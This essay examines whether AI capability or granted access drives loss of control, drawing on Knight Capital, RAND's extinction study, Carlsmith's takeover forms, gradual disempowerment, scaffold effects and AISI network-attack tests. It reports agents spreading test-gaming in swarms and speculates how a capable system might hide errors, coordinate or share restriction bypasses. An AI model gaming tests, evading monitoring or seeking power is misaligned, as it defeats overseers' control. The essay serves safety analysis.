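In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics in his field used to say they would start to worry about AI takeover when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. He thinks these things have now happened, and he has lost patience with people who respond by asking for new signs.

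This complaint applies only partly to Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote in the *Guide* that they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a mathematical breakthrough does not count against their view. Incidents in which agents break out of containment do count against it, at least a little, because they concern control, which Narayanan and Kapoor had said did not seem hard.

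Their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI, has changed. In 2025 they held that their thesis would survive it, because the obstacles to power lie outside the system, and that the field was nowhere close to it. In a footnote, they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Narayanan made this caveat part of the thesis in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk given at a machine learning conference in Seoul that July. He said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

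The rest has changed much less. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan, takes its title from the old argument. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organization. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. They want many defences against AI risk, of which alignment is only one.

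They also see a widening gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. This is decent evidence that AI cannot yet do a researcher's whole job, but weaker evidence that self-improvement is far off, because AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions. METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that this is happening there.

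### Where the predictions differ

Forecasts of capability will not settle the dispute. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Even if Kokotajlo is right about the date, those AIs might be unable to do much that people had not allowed.

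Narayanan and Kapoor have offered two tests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. Only a clear and lasting lead for AI would contradict this. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI outperformed professional canvassers, counts somewhat against the second prediction. They could fairly answer that the donors may have been glad to give, and that a few pence is a small sacrifice.

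Other observations would give more direct evidence of whether capability turns into power. The expectations in the table follow from the two positions, but neither side has formally committed to them.

| What to watch | If power depends mainly on resources and institutions | If capability readily becomes power |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents as models improve | Ordinary fixes keep them rare and minor | Each generation gets past the last one's fixes |
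| An agent with a little money and no legal identity | It stalls at identity checks and competition | It finds people to act for it and keeps growing |
| A large jump in AI's research skill | Trials, construction and lawmaking stay slow and still hold AI back | AI shortens the slow steps or finds ways around them |
| Managers who want to overrule an AI they depend on | They can do so at a bearable cost | They cannot follow its decisions or afford to undo them |

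Companies could begin measuring break-ins now, because they run the agents and keep the logs. OpenAI's breach in July could support either side so far, since the agents got through but the company then tightened its restrictions. Better evidence will come from how long the tighter restrictions last against stronger models and how much useful work OpenAI has to give up to keep them in place.

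## Whether granted power alone can make a modest system critical

A system can also have great power and almost no intelligence. In the toy model, access makes up for any lack of capability, so even a system with a capability of 1 would be critical if people granted it 100 units of access. No one has tested that extreme with a real system, but simple programs with direct control over valuable things have failed badly, and one cost its owner more than $460 million in 2012.

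### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains how the program failed.

SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On August 1, customer orders reached that server with the switch on. Power Peg started without its counter,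 so it kept sending orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it did not want, and the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%. The program could do so much harm without intelligence because it was fast, had direct access to the market and had no automatic stop. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

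But SMARS did nothing to protect itself. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but nobody treated them as warnings. The program could not hide its trades, copy itself elsewhere or reconnect once people had cut it off. The staff themselves prolonged the failure by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. A capable system that wanted to keep trading might have deleted the emails and kept its positions small enough to escape attention.

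People could learn from this failure, but only if they looked beyond the immediate fault. Knight had already had a chance to do that in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Severe harm and lasting loss of control

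Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more damage and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. Their mildest category covers anything that costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapt from a US government threshold for national-level events. Knight's loss would fall into that category. But they use the same economic estimate for both ratings, so their chart cannot show an extremely severe disaster that leaves people in control.

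A nuclear war started by a simple program might be such a disaster. Suppose the nuclear powers connected all their weapons to a program that launches everything when three sensors report an attack. The program would be simpler than SMARS, and three faulty sensors could set it off. Officials could unplug it a minute later, and it would not resist, but they could not call back the missiles.

Whether this program would be critical depends on what people could do afterwards. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes his team's study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that even firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone, because people are too widely dispersed and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.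 Vermeer adds that a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The survivors would know what had happened, and no machine would stop them from rebuilding without such a program. So by Vermeer's estimate, the launch program could cause the worst disaster in history and still not reach the critical regime. That conclusion is uncertain because his team studied only extinction. If civilization never recovered, the catastrophe would be irreversible even though people survived.

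The team also identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without people to support it. The launch program has only the control, and granting it more weapons would not give it the other three. This is a reason to doubt that access can replace capability as smoothly as it does in the toy model.

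Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly. Once people had permanently lost control, the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a strong objection to treating extinction as the only test, but it makes the launch program look less critical, because the program controls nothing after the missiles launch. A simple program lacks the skills to keep power from people who want it back.

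The one clear exception would be a smoke detector connected to a weapon that could kill everybody. Granted power alone would then be enough, and the toy model would be right, although the danger would come almost entirely from the weapon. Vermeer's team did not find that anyone has such a weapon ready. It judged that each of its extinction scenarios would be immensely difficult to carry out and that none could happen by accident.

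### Power spread over many systems

People could also divide power among many systems, none of which could do irreversible harm alone. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes three collective forms of decisive strategic advantage from the kind a single AI might hold.

| Form | When AIs have it | How hard it is to avoid, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A set of AIs would succeed if they worked together to take over, and they are able to do so | Harder than an advantage for one AI, because people will probably rely on other AIs to restrain that one |
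| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if many AIs sought it within a short period, even without working together | Hardest, because stopping the AIs from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term form, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith notes that AIs that could win by acting together might be unable to coordinate, for instance because they have no private way to communicate. People could also defend themselves by relying less on AI and more on ordinary software whose behavior they can verify. He thinks such measures could work for AIs somewhat smarter than humans but would be hard to maintain against much smarter ones.

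Correlated failure is a more realistic concern for modest systems, because it does not require them to be clever enough to conspire. Suppose a country depends on 100 automated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in any month, and can cope with up to ten failures at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten in a month is below one in 100 million. If a shared flaw means they all fail together, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so testing each system separately would not reveal the difference. Knight's servers all had the same dormant fault, which was a small version of this problem.

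A single event could also prompt several power-seeking AIs to act, such as a war or one AI's visible attempt to gain power. Others might join that attempt to share the gains or because they expect people to tighten restrictions afterwards. Carlsmith quotes Christiano's description of a "correlated automation failure", in which a shock makes a few systems misbehave and the resulting disruption pushes more systems into conditions they were not trained for. Such a cascade could do enormous damage even if the systems were fairly simple. It would become a permanent loss of control only if the damage were irreparable or some of the systems kept the power they had gained.

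### How cheating spreads among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which suggest that an agent's behavior often depends on what other agents do. This dependence makes correlation matter more. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

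Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which labeled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a reviewer reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

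Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, but the record did not label any code as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters reached 30% when the honest agents said nothing, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

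This is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can badly underestimate how often they will break a rule together. The agents only had to read one another's work, without conspiring. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread. Agents may see an accepted cheat as permission, and the cheat also shows them working code. The second would be worrying in a security setting, where an agent that found a way around a restriction could leave the method for others in a shared file.

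The experiments provide much less evidence about takeover. Cheating gave the agents no extra access and did not require them to hide anything, risk being shut down or keep up a plan for weeks. Every task was a programming problem that an agent could not pass honestly. The habit also did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent continued from only the first one's notes, most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

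The choice of model mattered too. All the agents in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model, which makes similar behavior more likely. In a separate experiment, Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, and the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A network that mixed models might have stopped the spread, although Vaid did not test one. Companies that want independent safeguards have some reason not to build them all on the same model.

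### Losing influence without a takeover

One commenter under *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* argued that people could lose control before any AI or group of AIs had a decisive advantage, because keeping humans in control becomes a handicap as AI grows more capable. In the best-known version of this idea, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that they will need them less as AI improves.

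The argument covers three areas. In the economy, AI takes over people's jobs and then the decisions about what to produce. In politics, governments that no longer depend on citizens' work have less reason to listen to them. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working and feeding themselves would not have lasted, but that check disappears when AI does the work. Losses in one area also worsen losses in the others. For example, people with less income have less political influence, and a culture that admires AI may encourage them to give up the influence they have left.

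In this account, people give AI systems power through many separate decisions that may each look sensible, and no AI has to escape, lie or use force. But the systems are not modest, since they have to outperform human experts in many fields before institutions can do without people. People hand over power because the systems are this capable.

Disempowerment may begin before AI can replace people completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants lead those teams to produce work at odds with human values, and the teams still win because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still do part of it.

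In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both that humans lose their influence and that they never again have a realistic way to regain it. A government that follows an AI's advice every day does not meet the second condition if it could still dismiss the AI and manage without it.

Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would lose power if alignment were solved. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI did all the work, its human owners would receive the income, and governments could tax any wages that AIs earned. Most people might lose their power, but a small group of owners and officials would keep theirs. That group would have a strong incentive to stay in power, and if alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers could warn it of threats. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely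 than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Supporters of the argument reply that formal owners may not have control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say over it. The example supports them only partly, because British kings did not lose their power just by delegating it. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded. A better reply is that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so the owners would be safe only as long as the state still served them.

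Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be a good thing. He finds the argument most convincing when AIs are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. In his example, companies compete to sell flattering assistants that play down long-term dangers, and customers come to prefer them. People would then have time to respond but would want to less and less. He still suspects this might not last, because people would have millions of AIs working on alignment in the meantime.

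*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios leave out how people react. These scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so in them society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, possibly well before the most advanced AI arrives.

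That complaint is fair, and it makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance can also be dangerous. Carlsmith names a breakdown in the social order as a time when many AIs might seek power at once, and Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during such a period. If people push back while they can still run things without AI, they risk a damaging conflict, but if they wait until AI runs the power grid and the army, the conflict itself could be the shock that sets off a correlated failure.

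## How tools and computing budgets blur the distinction

Calling one system modest and another highly capable assumes that each has a definite level of capability, like the adviser's 30 in the toy model. Nobody can measure that level by itself, because someone must first decide which tools the model gets, how long it may work and what it can access at the start. The same model may look modest or highly capable depending on those decisions, so every measurement of capability partly reflects the access the model was given.

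### What a scaffold adds

By itself, a language model only turns one text into another. Suppose a company asks a model to fix a fault in a large program. Without a scaffold, the model has to write the correction in one go, after seeing only as much of the program as fits into the request. A scaffold can help in several ways while the model's parameters stay exactly the same:

- It can run tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model can then open the files that matter.
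- It can keep a memory. The model writes notes to a file and sees them again later, so the job can outgrow the amount of text the model takes in at once.
- It can give the model another attempt after a failure.
- It can check the work, for instance by running the program's own tests.
- It can run several copies in parallel, each following a different idea.
- It can allow a longer computation, in which the model writes out pages of reasoning before it commits to an answer.

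Some of these help little on their own. If a model solves a problem in one of five attempts on average, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 89% of the time. But if nobody can tell which solution is correct and the scaffold picks one at random, the success rate is still 20%. A reliable test for correct solutions raises it to 89%. Repeated attempts therefore help most in fields like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

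Checking also matters a great deal on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 32-step task right 95% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 19% of the time. If the scaffold catches every mistake and lets the model retry the step once, the success rate rises to 92%. An evaluator who saw only the 19% figure might report that the model cannot do the task, although its skill at each step is the same in both cases.

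### Gains without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains in a common unit. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing power *C* and then give it a tool. If they would have needed a larger amount, *C*′, to train a model that performs equally well without the tool, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

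For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so on these tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have. The table gives this estimate and three others.

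| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| An agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself and keeps notes | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher |
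| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. The unit also makes the gains look broader than they are, because a calculator improves little besides arithmetic, while more training tends to improve a model at nearly everything. Some techniques also changed the model's parameters. Developers had to train Toolformer to use its tools, though this took only about 0.1% of the original training computation.

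Many of the techniques worked only once a model was large enough. This roughly fits the toy model's assumption that access multiplies capability, because a tool adds more to a system that can use it well.

A gain can also move from the scaffold into the model. In 2023, users had to ask models to reason step by step. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason at length without being asked, which moved this feature from the prompt into the parameters. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies this on a small scale, using puzzles and strings of nested parentheses. In the study, a second model was trained to reproduce what a model of the same size could do with a scaffold. It could match at least one simpler version of that model and scaffold. Developers may therefore count the same gain as access at first and as capability later.

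### One model under several scaffolds

More recent studies keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on questions designed to test general AI assistants. The choice of scaffold alone changed the score of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, by as much as 28 percentage points.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports larger differences ("harness" is another word for scaffold). When evaluators replaced a scaffold for software engineering with a general-purpose one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. These drops were much larger than the differences between models in the same scaffold. However, different teams built the scaffolds, which differed in so many ways that nobody can say which part caused the drops.

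*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, found that the scaffold made little difference. Three models each attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7%, and the scaffold 0.3%. One likely reason is that even the simplest scaffold let the model type commands into a computer. A good programmer with a command line can write most other tools, so the extra tools in the other two scaffolds added little. Developers can also train models to work well in different scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model of that name performed well across eight scaffold configurations, and credits the variety of tools and formats in its training data.

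Small tests can also exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting moved a model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but rerunning a test unchanged could move it by two.

The evidence is fairly consistent with the idea that a scaffold matters a lot when it leaves out something the model needs and very little once the model has the essentials. Better models probably need less help from scaffolds on tasks they have nearly mastered but still depend on them at the limit of their ability, which is where evaluators look for dangerous capabilities. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives some support for the idea that better models need less help. The older GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of programming problems depending on its scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2%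 and 77.6%. Starace had predicted the same pattern but found it only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a more elaborate scaffold.

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds, but each time it solved six that it failed in the other. Between them, the two runs solved 38 of the 39. Some of that gain may be luck, since a second run in the same scaffold would also have solved a few new tasks. Either way, someone who ran both and could recognise the right answers would get 97% from a model whose reported score was 82%.

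### Twelve successes out of twelve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI took five months to build the network with help from a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models.

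| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error helped the model by giving it access it was not meant to have.

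The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence that capability explains much of the result. AISI disabled Sol's safeguards too, but Sol never succeeded. If Sol had the same head start, then an undefended network and some extra access were not enough, and the two Astra models had a skill that Sol lacked.

Switching off the safeguards does not weaken that conclusion, because it does not make a model more skilled. But it makes the result a poor guide to what a customer could do with the public version.

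The head start is a bigger problem. In the toy model's terms, AISI set *a*₀ higher than it had planned. The runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra could turn that access into control of the network, but not whether it could have gained the access itself. Earlier AISI tests had a similar limit by design. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI concluded only that the model could attack such networks "where access to a network has been gained". Such tests are good evidence about whether a system can expand access it already has, but much weaker evidence about how it gains access in the first place.

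The lack of defenders in AISI's network matters because the models may not have improved much at evading them. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85% for Sol. At evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. AISI's network tested the skills that had improved but not evasion, which had barely changed. A defended network might have stopped many of the 23 successful runs.

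Irregular also found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", while AISI describes a hardened network on which attacks succeeded every time. The two evaluators evidently mean different things by "hardened". The difference matters because a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support that rating for both Astra models. Even a threshold meant to describe a model's capability therefore depends on how strong the targets are.

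### How long a model may work

Both Astra models succeeded every time because AISI let them keep going. The median times imply that if AISI had stopped each run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at least six of its 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in no more than five of its 11. With a five-hour limit, both would have scored zero, since the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. A test with that limit could have shown no difference between either of them and Sol.

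AISI's measurements of progress include such a limit. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the estimate's condition that the model use no more than 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments it processes and generates. A task that a model needs three million tokens to finish therefore counts as one it cannot do.

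A larger budget does not always help. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, because failing runs continued without making progress. The Decoder notes that AISI's tests cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of its plan during a long attack. More time would do little for a model that lacks the skill, but a scaffold with better notes might fix the problem of losing track.

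The Astra models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. Such a tool is an affordance that exists only because of the model's capability. Withholding ready-made tools limits what a model can do if it programs poorly, but a model that programs well may need only an hour to write a replacement.

### A language model in a robot's body

A new kind of access can also reveal abilities that nobody would find in a text conversation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model moved the robot by writing and running code inside a programming scaffold.

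The models attempted ten tasks, such as putting a box on a shelf or watering plants. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and then ten scored ones with different rooms, lighting and details. Every scored episode started afresh, and the model kept only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Nearly half of Astra's successes came from three tasks it performed perfectly: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there. Across 90 attempts, the models put a total of five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

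Those failures are relevant to whether AI could manage without people, an ability that Vermeer's team at RAND listed among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. A system that cannot load a dishwasher with this body and scaffold could not maintain a power station with them either.

How a model controls a robot can greatly affect how well it performs. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes experiments with GPT-6 Astra and a real two-armed robot. When the model chose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easy test. When it controlled the arms directly from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder one. Somebody who had tried only the ready-made movements would have concluded that Astra was bad at robotics. This was one company's experiment on one robot, but it shows that testing a model through a plausible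 interface can miss most of what it can do.

The robot's notes from practice are harder to classify. Sharkey and colleagues count a database that a system consults as part of the system, so on their view a model with notes is more capable than the same model without them. But the notes are files that anyone could copy or delete, so a company could remove some of the robot's skill without changing the model, much as it could revoke a login.

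### Two safe parts

Developers increasingly build systems from several agents and tools, which they may test one at a time. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that such tests cannot guarantee the whole system is safe. Like Khoo and colleagues, Spera uses "capability" to cover access as well as skill.

In Spera's framework, each rule specifies which capabilities together produce another one. To find out what a system can do, one starts with the capabilities it has and applies every rule whose required capabilities are all present, repeating this until no new capabilities appear. The system is safe if the final collection contains no forbidden capabilities.

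Suppose the online shop has two agents. The first can read customers' records but cannot send anything outside the company. The second can email anyone but cannot read the records. The company wants to prevent a leak, and there is one rule:

{read records, send email} → leak

The rule does not apply to the first agent because it cannot send email, or to the second because it cannot read the records, so each is safe alone. If the company lets them work together, the pair can both read the records and send email, and a leak becomes possible. This one example is enough to prove that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

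Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper applies the idea to AI agents (Spera works at a company that makes them, and has a provisional patent on the methods). Spera also examines 900 recorded tasks that required several tools, and finds that 42.6% included a step with more than one prerequisite. Combinations are therefore common, but it may be that hardly any are dangerous. An AI travel agent that needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight would count as one.

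The theorem is also less discouraging than it sounds, because in the same framework every part of a safe system is safe. A developer who checks 20 components together does not have to check the more than one million smaller combinations. But this check needs a complete list of rules, and nobody has one for a highly capable model, which can find combinations that its developers missed. The framework also cannot represent monitoring, because adding a component never removes a possibility, whereas a real company could add a filter that stops the second agent from emailing customers' records.

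The same reasoning applies to the company's server-configuring model and its cloud login. The danger can't be divided between them, because removing either one removes the whole danger.

### Whether the distinction survives

One could conclude from this that capability and access can no longer be distinguished. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* calls the effects of model and scaffold "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which solutions are available and the model determines how well it uses them. *Mingbird* (2026), a paper about a scaffold for small models, cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed from one scaffold to another. When that happens, which model is more capable depends on the scaffold. The distinction blurs further when models write their own tools, or when training teaches them to do what a scaffold used to do for them.

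But a model and its scaffold can interact and still be different things. In one scaffold described in the survey mentioned above, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the success rate from 49.0% to 73.2%. Sonnet 4.5's fall from 68% to 34% came from changing the scaffold while keeping the same model. Evaluators could change either one while holding the other fixed, and a developer who wants to make a system safer can do the same.

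The distinction between an AI's capability and the power it is given holds as long as people always state capability relative to access. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a hardened network is incomplete unless it adds that the model did so in about 15 hours for $168, with its safeguards off, no defenders and some extra access at the start. A company can then compare those conditions with the ones in which it plans to use the model. Evaluators have not always given such details. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) says that existing evaluations do not account for differences in scaffolds and in the number of tokens agents use.

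When the conditions are stated, a model has a different level of capability for each set of conditions, which makes the results harder to summarize. The results also go out of date, because somebody may build a better scaffold a month after the test, and anyone could do so for a published model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. They do not specify how large the buffer should be, but differences of 28 or 34 points between scaffolds suggest that a few points would not be enough.

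A more serious difficulty is that a capable system might not stay within the stated conditions, so evaluators also need to test models with the access they could plausibly obtain. For a network like Zero Energy, they would run one set of tests from the intended starting point, another with the extra access and a third against active defenders. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all three, withholding a little access would offer very little protection against it. If it succeeded only with the extra access, the people who control that access would still partly determine how dangerous it is.

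## Why AI systems are given more autonomy as they improve

The people who control an AI system's access usually expand it as the system improves. Greenblatt expects people to give more capable AIs more freedom to act because doing so is productive. In the toy model, a system could become critically dangerous just because its owners always granted access in proportion to its skill. Most of the pressures on owners to expand access would exist even if every AI were perfectly aligned.

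### The price of a human check

A company gains more from giving an AI system a permission when the system is more capable. Suppose an online shop saves $100 each time a model repairs a server and loses $50 each time it botches the repair. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would lose the shop an average of $5 per attempt, so the shop wouldn't give it a login. A model that succeeds 95% of the time would save an average of $92.50 per attempt, and the shop would miss out on that money by withholding the login.

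Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as a model gets faster. If the model needs ten seconds to prepare a change and an employee needs two minutes to check it, each change takes 130 seconds. A model ten times as fast would cut that only to 121 seconds. Dropping approval would speed up the slower model's work 13-fold and the faster one's 121-fold.

Approval is still worth paying for only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose the employee costs $60 an hour, so a two-minute check costs $2, and she catches 80% of the model's errors. Almost every error costs the company $400, but one in 10,000 destroys its customer records and costs $1 million, so the average error costs about $500. A check therefore saves, on average, the model's error rate times 80% of $500.

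| Model's error rate | Value of a check | Cost of a check | Cheaper choice | Cost of the worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4.00 | $2.00 | Keep approval | $1 million |
| 1 in 200 | $2.00 | $2.00 | Either | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.40 | $2.00 | Drop approval | $1 million |

If the model makes 10,000 changes a day, dropping approval saves $20,000 a day, the wages of about 42 full-time reviewers. The worst error is less likely on any one change than before, but it does just as much damage, and it may even happen more often. With approval, reviewers miss 20 errors a day from the model that errs once in 100 changes, so the company loses its records about once every 500 days. Without approval, the model that errs once in 1,000 changes makes only ten errors a day. But if the company gives it ten times as much work because it no longer has to wait for reviewers, the model makes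 100 errors a day, and the company loses its records about once every 100 days.

The company may also ignore damage to other people. If the worst error did $1 billion of damage, but the company had only $1 million to lose, its calculation would not change. If it counted the damage to everyone, it would value a check on the better model at about $80, or 40 times what the check costs.

These figures are based on the assumption that errors are accidents. A misaligned system waiting for a good opportunity might make very few errors before its first serious one, like Yudkowsky's borrower who repays the ten dollars. The company could then learn very little about the worst error from a falling error rate.

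### How well people check

Human reviewers probably catch fewer than 80% of errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each action before taking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

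If the shop's reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, requiring approval would stop being worthwhile once the model made fewer than about one error in 34 changes, instead of one in 200. A company that checks carelessly therefore has a reason to grant autonomy to a less capable model.

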